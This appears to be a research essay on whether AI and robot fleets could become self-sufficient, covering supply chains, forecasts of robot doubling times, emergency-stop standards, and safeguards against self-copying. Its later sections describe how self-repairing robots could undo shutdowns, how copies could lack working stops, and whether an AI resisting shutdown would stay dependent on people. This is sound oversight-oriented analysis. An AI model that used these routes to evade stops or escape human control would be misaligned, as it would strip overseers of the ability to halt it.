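Chips last because they have no moving parts to wear out. If 5 per cent of a fleet's computers failed each year, 60 per cent would still work after ten years. By then a fleet without new actuators would have stopped almost completely, and every robot stripped for joints would have left a spare computer, usually a working one. For at least some years, a chip embargo would therefore have little effect on existing robots, but it would soon limit how many new ones anybody could build. It would affect the AI's data centres in much the same way.

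Stockpiles change these times a great deal, and they can be cheap. The IEA estimates that a stockpile of all the magnets other countries buy from China in a year would cost about $180 million a year to maintain, not counting the initial purchase. A single robot company would need only a tiny fraction of that stockpile.

### Simpler robots

People built today's supply chains to make excellent parts cheaply and in huge numbers. Machines that only had to keep themselves running could use heavier, slower or more expensive parts, so they might need a much shorter supply chain.

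This argument works best for magnets. Ferrite magnets, which consist mostly of iron oxide, contain no rare earths and are already common in loudspeakers and small motors. But the IEA puts their strength at about a tenth of that of neodymium magnets. If a humanoid needed ten times the volume of magnet, its 4 kilograms of magnets would become about 27, because ferrite is about two thirds as dense. That is a lot for a walking robot to carry, though a good designer could reduce it. The extra weight matters much less for a pump or a factory arm bolted to the floor, and many industrial motors have no permanent magnets.

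A milder change would be to leave out only the dysprosium and terbium. Magnets without them keep most of their performance and should fall outside the April 2025 controls, but they tolerate less heat. Manufacturers are also trying iron nitride, which contains no rare earths and could in theory nearly match neodymium magnets, but it is unproven at scale. Japan's experience suggests how much such efforts can reduce demand. After China restricted exports in 2010, Japanese companies redesigned their motors with government help, and the country's demand for rare earths is still nearly 30 per cent below its 2010 level.

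Reducers have substitutes too. Cycloidal drives, which use a wobbling disc instead of a flexing cup, are easier to produce in quantity. Hydraulic joints use oil pressure instead of a separate electric motor and reducer in every joint, but they need pumps, seals and accurate valves.

Simplification helps much less with chips. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and a small workshop with good equipment could plausibly make something similar to run a motor. Nvidia's B200, a processor for running AI, has 208 billion. Electron-beam machines can draw very fine circuits without ASML's equipment, but only bit by bit, which is far too slow for normal production. An AI that was willing to wait might accept that speed for a few chips. It would still need pure silicon, pure chemicals and hundreds of other process steps. In the meantime, it could not run a large AI model on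 the simple chips.

### Scavenged parts

Robots might not need to make parts if they could salvage enough of them. An electric car's motor contains 2 to 4 kilograms of neodymium magnets, about as much as a humanoid robot does, and people bought more than 17 million electric cars in 2024. Cars could therefore supply plenty of magnets, but in the wrong shape. Recutting them is hard because sintered magnets are brittle, and the IEA lists precise cutting among the skills that are scarce outside China. Recyclers can also grind old magnets into powder and press it into new ones, which avoids most of the chemical processing but still requires a press and a furnace.

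Whole actuators would be more useful. The world's factories have more than four million industrial robots. At six joints each, that makes more than 24 million actuators, over 800 times as many as in the example fleet. Most are too heavy for a humanoid, but robots could use them to keep other factory arms running. Matching parts by model, testing them and adapting their software would be varied work, which robots still do badly, though better software could change that.

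Salvaged computers would probably be enough to control a robot, since modern cars carry processors that can interpret camera images. Replacing a data centre's processors is harder, because they have to exchange data at very high speed, which a collection of old phones and car computers could not do. An AI could look for the right processors in other data centres, but there are far fewer of those than cars, and their owners guard them much more closely.

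## Forecasts of machines that maintain and multiply without people

In January 2026, Cotra defined self-sufficient AI as AI systems and machines that could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every person suddenly died. They would make everything they need, unlike robots that rely on spare parts and salvage, which eventually stop working.

At first the AIs would only have to stay switched on, using robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house their chips. To multiply, they could begin by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Eventually they would need more hardware, which would require mining quartz, turning it into wafers and chips, and building data centres and power stations. Over the long run they would also have to survive rare disasters, such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids, and find substitutes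 for materials that ran short.

By this definition, an AI that knew how to do all this would not be self-sufficient until it had enough machines in place to do the work. If people still maintained the power stations by hand, the AI might lose its electricity before it could build robots to take over the maintenance. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist.

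She also expects a period when nobody can tell whether AI is self-sufficient, because people still do a few of the jobs and it is unclear how easily they could be replaced. Overseers could not easily find out, since the only direct test is to withdraw all the people.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, debated this with her in Asterisk in 2026. He put the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. If the yearly chance is constant, Cotra's forecast implies a chance of at least 6.7 per cent in each of the next ten years, and Lee's implies at most about 0.5 per cent in each of the next twenty.

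Cotra and Lee disagree about why today's humanoids aren't very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their software, in which case existing robot bodies could become useful soon after the software improves. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it.

There is evidence for both views. The ALOHA arms made millimetre-accurate insertions with simple grippers and no force sensors. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers with no sense of touch. But the trainers in Liuzhou had great trouble getting usable movements from humanoids, even though people were controlling them. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if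 people redesigned other machines to suit them, perhaps with bigger knobs.

Lee also stresses the cost of repairs, because nobody would buy a robot that had to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches, and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee suspects that maintenance and thin profits are part of the reason.

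This argument is about what companies will buy, and an AI trying to survive could put up with worse robots. Even if every robot in a fleet failed weekly, repairs might take only 6 per cent of the fleet's labour, based on the calculation in an earlier section, provided it had the parts. But the AI would have to start with robots that people had built, and companies will not build hundreds of millions of robots that lose money.

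Lee expects that going from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots will take 10 to 20 years. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that humanoid production has been doubling every six months. They do not trust that trend, because it starts from almost nothing and few buyers put the robots to productive work, so they ask what would happen if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027. In that case, they think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

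If factories made 2 million robots in 2031 and doubled their output every year, the total would pass 100 million in 2036. If they started at 10 million, it would pass that mark in 2034. Reaching a billion would take about three more years in either case. That is roughly 10 to 12 years after the breakthrough, which is within Lee's range. So Lee and Cotra may disagree more about when a robot will be worth making in such numbers than about how fast factories can expand.

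### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Tacit knowledge is what people have learned from experience but never recorded. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something specific, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a fault.

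Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on this work, because automating it is profitable. She also argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out what was missing by reading textbooks and experimenting.

Her first reply seems the stronger one for chips. A wafer spends months in the plant, so an AI that had to wait for finished chips could complete only a few rounds of trial and error a year, although it could test many wafers at once and inspect them between steps. Training AI on the work beforehand avoids the delay, but it also gives up a means of control, because people can refuse to share what only they know but can't easily take it back once an AI has learned it.

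Lee doubts that automating the remaining jobs in a chip plant would bring much profit, since machines already do most of the routine work and the savings would be a few thousand salaries. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, replied that a shortage of trained workers is holding back new plants in America. Cotra added that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the largest manufacturer of advanced chips, can supply. Both points are good reasons to expect more automation in chipmaking, but they apply less to the thousands of ordinary products that chip plants and power stations also need. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the work of making those products.

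Lee expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of most jobs while people do the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot or unloading a self-driving lorry. A company has no commercial reason to automate the last 1 per cent if a person can do it more cheaply. AI could not be self-sufficient without automating that work too, so ordinary competition might bring it close to self-sufficiency but no further.

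Cotra and Lee also discussed what would change their minds over the next two or three years.

| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Robot control makes no progress with varied tasks | Cotra's date is too early |
| Robots take over more jobs in chipmaking and power supply | Cotra's forecast is on track |
| Humanoids spread quickly, even with mediocre hands | Lee's date is too late |
| Robots become cheaper and easier to repair than expected | Lee's date is too late |
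| Robotics advances but few companies want humanoids | People will remain essential, as Lee expects |

Production is fairly easy to track, but repairability is not, because humanoid makers publish so little about failures. Cotra would also like someone to go through every step of producing chips and power and record which jobs people do and which robots do. Repeating this every year would probably be more informative than asking experts for new forecast dates.

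These observations would provide little evidence about a stranger possibility that Cotra takes seriously. A very intelligent AI might direct laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and might therefore never need a robot industry. Lee thinks such machines would take decades to develop.

### Two estimates of doubling time

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines how fast robots could multiply once they can do all physical work. It describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers, for example through their phones. Output rises about tenfold because workers are more productive, firms are better run and more people do manual work. Then robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. Finally, microscopic machines take over production and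 multiply even faster, because smaller machines take less time to build.

For the start of the second stage, Forethought estimates a doubling time of about a year, meaning that the number of robots would double in that time. It reaches this figure in two ways. One is to divide the value of the buildings and equipment in American manufacturing by the value that manufacturers add each year:

$5.4 trillion / $2.6 trillion a year = about 2 years

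Forethought's note inverts this ratio and gives both amounts in billions, but its answer is right. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2026) puts the value added by manufacturers in 2022 at $2.668 trillion.

The $5.4 trillion is harder to confirm. It is plausible, since it would be 16 per cent of the $33.7 trillion for all private business assets of this kind in the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025). The U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Financial Report* (2026) gives a much lower figure of $2.37 trillion for the property and equipment of manufacturing corporations at the end of 2025, which would make the answer ten months. But company accounts record equipment at its purchase price less depreciation, and replacing it would usually cost more.

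Forethought gets from two years to one mainly by assuming that AI managers would make the same factories two to four times as productive. This assumption is a guess, but a reasonable one if the AI is as capable as Forethought supposes.

The other estimate asks how long a humanoid would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, the sum is

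$100,000 / $240,000 a year = 0.42 years, or 5 months

The note inverts this ratio too. Forethought then raises the result to between one and two years, because robots multiplying this fast would need new factories built very quickly. It then halves that figure because AI would do the design and management that people are now paid for. The final estimate is about a year in the main text but "a few years" in the appendix.

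Today's robots fall far short of the assumed double productivity. UBTech estimated that its Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as a person. At that rate, the robot's work would be worth $60,000 a year and it would take 20 months to pay for itself, before any of the other adjustments.

### Robots that wear out

Both sums give a payback time, which is how long machines take to produce as much as they cost. If new machines start work at once, their number doubles in only 0.69 times the payback time, because the new machines help to build the next ones. But neither sum subtracts the machines that wear out. With a payback time of P years and an average working life of L years, the number of robots grows each year by a fraction

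g = 1/P − 1/L

and the doubling time is 0.69/g. The table assumes a payback time of one year.

| Average working life | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | 8 months |
| 5 years | 10 months |
| 2 years | 17 months |
| 18 months | 25 months |
| 1 year | The number never grows |

Agility assumes that its Digit robot will last five years, so ordinary wear need not slow growth much. But if robots lasted only about as long as they took to pay for themselves, they could only replace those that wore out. Lee's worry about repair costs therefore also applies to Forethought's model. Self-repair would help robots multiply as well as survive, as long as repairing a robot took less work than building a new one.

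### What acceleration implies

Products usually get cheaper as factories gain experience making them. Based on other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to grow twice as fast after it has doubled between one and five times, because robots will have become easier to make. For the American economy as a whole, the figure is about three doublings.

Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the speed of growth doubles after every three doublings. The first three take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months:

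3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … = 6 years

The number of robots would be infinite by the end of the sixth year, so something has to stop the process before then. It would become infinite after two years if the speed-up came after every doubling, and after ten years if it came after every fifth doubling.

Forethought puts the upper limit at 100 trillion robots, the number that could run on 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth if each used 100 watts, as a human body does. Reaching that limit from 100,000 robots takes 30 doublings. This would take 30 years at a steady one doubling a year, but just under six years with the acceleration described above, with the last few doublings taking 17 hours each.

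Those last doublings are not a literal forecast, because the learning curves do not come from industries that grew a billionfold. Energy would probably slow growth much earlier. A reader commenting on the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* argues that a solar-powered factory's energy needs limit how fast it can double. For example, if solar panels took six months to collect as much energy as their manufacture used, a robot industry that ran on them could not double in less than about four months. The 30 doublings would then take about 13 years.

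The early years matter more to overseers than the later ones, because most of the time available for a response would pass before the growth looked dramatic. Half of the six years pass during the first three doublings, when the number of robots grows only from 100,000 to 800,000.

### Counting every industry

Forethought's first estimate treats manufacturing as a single factory. In his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, looks at about 400 American industries separately. He uses government tables of what each industry buys from every other, and a method that goes back to von Neumann.

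Binder calculates the fastest rate at which all industries can grow together, assuming that AI and robots do all the work but production methods otherwise stay the same. As a simple example, suppose an economy makes a single product, and $100 of equipment produces $100 of output a year. If $50 of that output goes on materials and energy and $10 replaces worn-out equipment, $40 is left for expansion, so the economy can grow by 40 per cent a year.

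| What the calculation includes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labour, with factories running day and night | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computers | 11 months |
| Dearer mining and energy as well | 12 months |
| Construction delays as well | 14 months |
| Consumption by people as well | 26 months |

This supports Forethought's figure of about a year, but only for an economy already organised to grow as fast as possible. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains that today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal to grow that fast. Binder therefore expects total output to take several years to double at first, and electricity generation to take about four.

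The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a doubling time of four to eight months if the machines can choose different production methods. Some of the better methods are old. For example, a 1947 steel mill needed more workers than a modern one but much less machinery, which is an advantage if robots make labour cheap.

Delays in starting new factories become more important at these speeds. If *r* is the growth rate without delays and T is the delay in years, the actual rate *g* satisfies

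g = r × e^(−gT)

With *r* = 2, production would double about every four months without a delay, or every seven months with a six-month delay. Making the factories twice as productive would cut the doubling time to two months without the delay, but only to five months with it.

A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced chip plants could be the bottleneck. Binder was sceptical because chips are a small share of the equipment an economy needs, but he had not investigated it in detail and said the problem might be hidden within a larger industry in his tables. This is a weakness of the method, because a few machines that only one company can make hardly show up in a table measured in dollars, however much depends on them.

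### The jobs that robots cannot do

All these doubling times assume that machines can do every necessary job. Binder acknowledges this, and argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. His calculations are good evidence that mining costs and construction delays alone would not keep growth slow in a fully automated economy. They can't show whether or when full automation will come, which is what Cotra and Lee disagree about.

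Binder considers what happens if some jobs are hard to automate. If people still had to do one job in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move into it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is a good reply to the claim that a few such jobs would prevent rapid growth, although Lee would add that the workers have to be in the right places, such as a particular mine in Chile.

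Rapid growth in the number of robots is poor evidence that AI has become self-sufficient, because an automated economy could be 20 times the size of today's and still depend on people. If people still did one job in 20 and they walked out, output could fall by more than a twentieth. If their work was repairing power lines or adjusting the machines in a chip plant, most other work would eventually stop.

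### Wartime speed

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, bases his estimate on history. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he predicted that companies with superintelligent AI, meaning AI far better than the best people at everything, would buy car factories and convert them to make robots. At first they would also hire millions of people, and the AI would coach them through each task by phone.

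Kokotajlo guesses that superintelligence could transform the economy about five times faster than the American economy changed during the Second World War. He reasons that the best industrialists work about twice as fast as other very good ones, and that a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast again. His scenario *AI 2027* therefore allows about a year for the change. As an upper bound on growth, he suggests that a robot economy might eventually double every few weeks, as grass does, or even every few hours, as algae do.

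According to Denain and Rivière, American wartime output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year, doubling every eight months. Growth five times as fast would double output every seven weeks. But the aircraft industry could take workers, metal and factories from the rest of the economy, and an economy that has to double everything has nowhere else to get them. Synthetic rubber, starting from almost nothing, took four years even with government funding.

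Kokotajlo replies that wartime planners also faced shortages and regulations, so the historical record already includes those delays. He has also looked into minerals that critics proposed as bottlenecks and found none scarce enough to change his conclusion. The factor of five is still open to question, and nobody can test it because no superintelligence has ever existed.

### What experts can judge

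No survey seems to have asked a broad group of experts when AI could maintain itself without people. In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) asked language models to score the difficulty of 21 technologies, including self-repair and the supply of spare parts. From these ratings, he concluded that complete independence could take more than a century at current levels of technology. The ratings may reflect what people had written about these technologies, but they are not independent expert opinions.

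Denain and Rivière have published a set of questions about robotics with Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts and scores them once the outcome is known. Over time, readers can use the scores to learn which forecasters to trust. The scores work well for forecasts of next year's robot production, but they can't help much with forecasts of self-sufficient AI, which would happen only once, if at all.

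Individual forecasts can also change quickly. Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence moved later, to 2028, while he was writing *AI 2027*, and then to 2029 within months of its publication, mostly because his team had improved its forecasting model. Experts are more reliable about work they know at first hand. Chip engineers, miners and power-station operators could say which of their tasks no robot can yet do, and how long their plant would run if nobody did them.

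## How robots are stopped, and how self-repair would change that

People will have to stop many robots before anyone knows whether Cotra or Lee was right about self-sufficient AI. Engineers have reliable ways to stop a factory machine, but they designed them to prevent accidents and assumed that a stopped machine stays stopped until a person restarts it. That assumption becomes doubtful once robots can repair one another.

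### Three kinds of stop

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop.

| Category | What happens | Allowed in an emergency? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The actuators lose power immediately | Yes |
| 1 | The machine slows down under power, then the actuators lose power | Yes |
| 2 | The machine slows down under power and the power stays on | No |

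A category 0 stop needs the least equipment. But a fast arm that loses power mid-swing may overshoot or drop its load, so a category 1 stop is often safer. wenglor's *Stop Category* restricts category 2 to changes of operating mode. The motors still have power after a category 2 stop, so a fault could set them moving again.

An emergency stop should not depend on the software that moves the robot, because that software may be what failed. Pressing the button typically breaks a circuit that carries current all the time, so a cut wire also stops the machine. The circuit acts on the drive, the electronics that supply the motor with current. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* matches the drive function "safe torque off" to category 0 and the timed version of "safe stop 1" to category 1. The timed version gives the motor a fixed time to slow down, then removes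 its torque whether or not it has stopped.

ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop* describes an industrial robot controller with dedicated safety inputs designed to keep working after a single fault. A technician can change a system parameter to choose between a category 0 and a category 1 stop, but the motors lose power in both cases.

The most important safety functions on industrial robots typically have to meet "performance level d", which means one dangerous failure every one million to ten million hours. If 10,000 robots each worked 5,000 hours a year, a given safety function would fail 5 to 50 times a year across the fleet. Most of these failures would do harm only if somebody needed the function before a test revealed the fault. The figures cover parts that fail at random, and separate rules cover design errors, but neither covers a robot that rewires the safety circuit.

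### Stopping a fleet from a distance

Nobody can run to the stop buttons on hundreds of robots. An operator could send them all a stop command, but the command won't arrive if the network is down or a receiver is broken. It is safer to send the robots a continual signal that permits them to run, so that a robot stops if the signal fails to arrive.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires remote-controlled machines to stop if they receive no validation signal within a set time. Autonomous mobile machines must have, "where relevant", a supervisory function that lets a person stop them remotely, and they must not run while that function is inactive. If machines work together, a stop control must also be able to halt related equipment whenever its continued operation may be dangerous.

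Robots that need a permission signal to keep running lose working time whenever the signal drops out. If a warehouse's WiFi fails ten times a day and each restart takes three minutes, every robot loses half an hour a day. The owner then has a good reason to make the robots wait longer before they stop, which also delays a deliberate shutdown.

The Regulation requires an easily accessible way to disconnect a machine's battery. Even a robot that doesn't respond to any signal stops when its battery runs down, usually within hours. But UBTech's Walker S2 can already swap its own battery, so overseers who rely on the battery running down would also have to switch off the chargers and lock away the charged packs.

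### Why cutting the power is not enough for a humanoid

A factory arm is usually safe with its power off and its brakes on, but a humanoid may not be, because it has to keep moving to stay balanced. Prather and Keller (2025) warn in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* that a humanoid may be unstable with its joints locked and can fall whenever it loses power. The average humanoid in their survey is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms, heavy enough to hurt anyone it falls on.

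There is little time to prevent a fall. If a humanoid of that height falls like a rigid pole, starting one degree past its balance point, it will reach a 45-degree tilt in about a second and a half.

A humanoid therefore usually needs a category 1 stop that lets it sit, kneel or lie down first. This requires working sensors, motion planning and balance control, but an emergency stop ought not to depend on such complex software. Prather and Keller add that no standard test exists for a robot's ability to keep or recover its balance. Failures per hour are also a poor measure of this ability, because success depends on the robot's posture and surroundings.

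A compromise could be a timer outside the main software that gives the robot, for example, five seconds to sit down and then cuts the power whether or not it has sat down. The robot would sometimes fall, and might injure someone or break expensive actuators, but it could not keep running by failing to sit down. No published standard seems to require such a timer for humanoids.

### What the standards and the law cover

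The 2025 revision of ISO's main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218-1, has sections on emergency, protective and normal stops, on preventing unintended restarts, and on cybersecurity. ISO (2025) limits the standard to workplaces that exclude the public. The standard does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around, and the one for driverless industrial trucks leaves out balancing robots, as ISO acknowledged when it proposed a new standard for them.

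That standard, ISO 25785-1, is still a committee draft. ISO intends it for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. It will not cover robots in homes, or robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September that the standard had no publication date, and that a new edition of the service robot standard was awaiting final approval.

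European law will arrive first. Most of the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and machines that reach the market earlier follow the 2006 rules, according to Baker McKenzie (2025). Several of its requirements bear on self-repair:

- Releasing an emergency stop may permit a restart but must not cause one.
- A machine must not change its own safety settings, even while learning, if the change could create a hazard.
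- A machine must record changes to its software, and logs of changes to its safety software must cover five years.

The Regulation exempts machines from needing an emergency stop if one would not reduce the risk. A maker of humanoid robots might try to use this exemption, but the Regulation also lets an emergency stop trigger "safeguard movements", which seems a better fit for a robot that needs to sit down when stopped. Separate rules cover how mobile machines brake while travelling.

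The rules for AI in machinery are less settled. In May 2026 the EU removed machinery from the part of its AI Act that imposes direct requirements on high-risk systems. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to the Machinery Regulation, according to *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026). Ståhl and Romani write for a trade union confederation, which fears that the new safeguards will be weaker.

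All these rules are meant to protect people near a machine. The Regulation requires "an appropriate operation" to release an emergency stop, but that clause does not require a person to perform it. In automatic mode, a machine may restart by itself after a stoppage if this creates no hazard. A fleet that restored a robot that people had switched off might therefore break few of these rules, as long as nobody was in danger.

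### What each level of ability changes

No published experiment seems to have tested how self-repair affects attempts to stop a robot, so what follows is inferred from how the machines work. It would apply even if the AI did not want to resist being stopped.

A robot that works around damage may treat a partial stop as a fault. If an overseer disabled one leg of a machine like the six-legged Paris robot to keep it in place, its software would probably look for a way to walk on the other five. Overseers should therefore cut power to every actuator and separately signal to the software that the stop is deliberate, so that it suspends its search. In a robot made of self-powered modules, the stop has to reach each module.

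Self-healing materials change very little, because stopping a robot normally does not damage it. They would matter only if people tried to disable a robot by cutting a soft actuator or tendon.

Swapping parts matters much more, because maintenance software that finds an unresponsive robot may schedule a repair, and a robot mechanic could then reconnect the battery or replace a part that people had removed. Technicians already put personal padlocks on a machine's power switch so that nobody turns it back on by mistake. Maintenance software would need an equivalent, a record of deliberate stops that it can read but not change. A physical lock would still be useful, although a robot with the right tool could remove it.

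The order in which people disable the robots would also matter. Suppose a fleet of 100 robots includes three that repair the others, each restoring one every 12 minutes, or 15 an hour in total. Two people who each disable one robot every ten minutes would stop only 12 an hour, so they would never get ahead while all three repair robots were running. If they disabled those three first, which would take up to 20 minutes, they could disable the other 97 in about eight hours. If every robot could do repairs, there would be no smaller group to disable first, and people would need a way to stop the whole fleet at once.

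Robots that repair robots could also disable an emergency stop by accident. If one repair in 1,000 leaves the stop broken, and each of 1,000 robots needs ten repairs a year, about ten robots a year will lose a working stop. They will otherwise behave normally, so only a test will find them. Testing the stop after every repair would solve most of this problem at little cost.

Once robots can make parts, removing one becomes a less effective way to disable them. A robot workshop could easily replace a missing bracket and perhaps a fuse, but not a processor. Overseers who want a robot to stay off should remove something the fleet can't make or take from another machine.

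Machines that build whole copies create the hardest problem, because a fleet stop reaches only machines with a working receiver, and a copy can work without one. If one copy in 100 lacks a working stop and passes the defect on to its own copies, about 50 of 1,024 machines will have no working stop after ten doublings. If the rest were stopped, those 50 could bring the number back to 1,024 in four to five doublings. Checking each copy before it starts work would be far easier than finding the faulty ones afterwards.

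### Keeping the building instructions elsewhere

Designers can also make machines that cannot copy themselves without people. Each of von Neumann's machines carries its own building description. In Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", a central computer keeps the description instead and sends the machines one simple instruction at a time, so the copying stops if the broadcast stops. Freitas and Merkle trace the idea to a 1992 book on molecular manufacturing by the engineer Eric Drexler.

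Freitas and Merkle list three advantages of controlling machines by broadcast from a central computer. The machines can be smaller and simpler, people can quickly redirect them to build something else, and the design is "inherently safe" because no machine can work alone. They say this safety is clearest when the central computer is large and under direct human control. If an AI runs that computer, the broadcast gives it an easy way to command the machines, and people have to stop the AI or the transmitter to stop them.

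The machines must also be unable to store what they receive. This was a natural assumption for molecular machines with almost no memory, but a modern robot could record months of instructions. Sitaker (2016) notes in *Approaches to limiting self-replication* that saving memory now seems a quaint reason to broadcast instructions, since even a tiny hobby computer has a gigabyte. Robots would therefore need deliberate limits on storage, which a software update or a replacement computer could remove.

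Commercial pressure works against this rule. Robots that do most of their computing on board, as IRON does, respond faster and keep working when the network fails. American restrictions on new foreign-made robots may speed up the shift to on-board software, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots pourraient accélérer le passage* (2026). As a compromise, a maker could let robots do their ordinary work offline but keep the instructions for building new robots at a central site. This would cause far fewer delays and interruptions, because copying is rarely urgent.

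### The Foresight guidelines

The Foresight Institute, an American organisation that promotes nanotechnology, held a workshop in February 1999 to draft safety rules for molecular manufacturing. Freitas and Merkle both helped write the resulting guidelines. As Freitas and Merkle report, the main principle is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The guidelines also recommend:

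- encrypting building instructions so that any copying error makes them unusable
- making machines depend on a broadcast, or on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature
- giving machines a termination date
- keeping an audit trail of copying

The encryption rule is meant to prevent evolution, in which small errors accumulate over generations and some of them help the machines to spread. It would suit robots well, because checking a digital file for errors takes little computation. According to *The Next Evolution*, many designers of self-copying manufacturing machines want to avoid evolution anyway, since it could produce unexpected behaviour.

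The vitamin rule is harder to apply to robots. A molecular machine that escaped into a forest would not find the artificial fuel it needs, but a robot in a city is surrounded by motors, batteries and chips. The robot would have to depend on something it cannot salvage or buy.

Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, defines an autonomous replicator as a device with both the equipment and the instructions to build a copy of itself. Removing either makes it non-autonomous. He proposes several layers of control in case one fails, but warns that a determined adversary could get round most of them. He also expects people to ignore rules that seem too strict, and law-abiding countries to fall behind if others ignore the rules.

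The guidelines were voluntary, and developers scored their own compliance from 0 to 5. Their first corporate supporter, the nanotechnology company Zyvex, employed both Freitas and Merkle, so its support is weak evidence of how other companies would have reacted. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the rules might be "a bit too cautious". The guidelines are a useful list of ideas, but nobody had built the machines they described, so they aren't evidence that companies would follow such rules under competition.

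### Parts, copies and records

People have some control over machines that need imported parts, but makers have no reason to preserve this dependence for its own sake, because every outside part adds cost and can delay production. Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, has asked the American government to reduce the industry's reliance on imported magnets, according to Le Fil Robotique. She wants a more secure supply, not robots that make magnets, so people would still run the magnet factories. But a company that found a cheap way for robots to make a critical part would probably use it.

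Authenticated parts could strengthen this control. Each actuator would contain a chip with a secret code, and a robot would not run with an actuator it could not authenticate. A genuine part from a scrapped robot would still pass, unless the maker tied each part to one robot and a person had to approve every transfer. This pairing could remove most of the benefit a fleet without spares gets from cannibalisation, as long as nobody bypassed the check.

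Makers may like this rule because it protects their sales of spare parts. Customers will not like it, because it raises the price of repairs and could leave them with useless robots if the maker goes bankrupt. An owner who breaks the lock to save money also makes it less effective for controlling robots.

A limit on copying can be very cheap. Sitaker suggests a manual step, such as having a person fit a final fuse in each new robot. If this took six minutes, making 100 million robots a year would require about 5,000 full-time workers for this step, a negligible cost for an industry of that size. But robots that can replace a finger could probably fit a fuse, so it would be better for the person to supply a code that works for only one robot and that the factory's computers cannot generate.

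Sitaker also proposes two types of robot, each of which can build only the other. Neither can multiply alone, so people could keep the two types at separate sites and control the traffic between them. This would require more transport and duplicate equipment, so a manufacturer would save money by putting both types at one site.

Repair records that people can inspect would help with all these rules. The European Union's Regulation is a start, but only national authorities can get its logs of safety software, and they must give a reason and use the logs only to check that a machine complies. Wider access would take little computing. Makers would resist it mainly because outsiders could see how often their robots fail.

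Records written by the machines also need an independent check. If a storeroom has issued 500 actuators but the fleet's records show only 450 replacements, an inspector should ask where the other 50 went.

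## Whether dependence on people and parts would limit an AI that resists shutdown

Authenticated parts and approval codes would keep robots dependent on people by design. AI systems already depend on people without any such design, because people run the power stations, repair the data centres and make the chips. Several writers argue that this dependence limits what an AI could do if it resisted shutdown. Their argument has four steps:

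1. An AI runs on hardware that wears out, and people maintain and replace that hardware.
2. Without people, the hardware would decay until the AI stopped.
3. An AI that wanted to keep running therefore could not afford to kill the people who maintain it.
4. People could stop the AI by withdrawing their support.

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed everybody today would probably destroy itself too. The power grid would fail without people to replace its broken parts, and GPUs, the processors that run most AI, last only about five to seven years. Economics from the Top Down's *No, AI Does Not Pose an Existential Risk to Humanity* (2023) goes further and puts the existential risk at "precisely zero" for as long as people maintain the AI's "body". It argues that somebody would shut down an AI that went rogue.

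Dependence could help people in three ways, and each relies on different conditions.

| Use of dependence | Who has to act | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring extinction | Nobody | The AI wants to survive and knows that it needs people |
| Enforcing shutdown | Whoever controls the power, parts or labour | They can find the AI's hardware, agree to cut it off and bear the cost |
| Buying time to detect a build-up | Whoever monitors AI and robots | Becoming independent takes a long time and leaves visible signs |

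### Why an AI might resist

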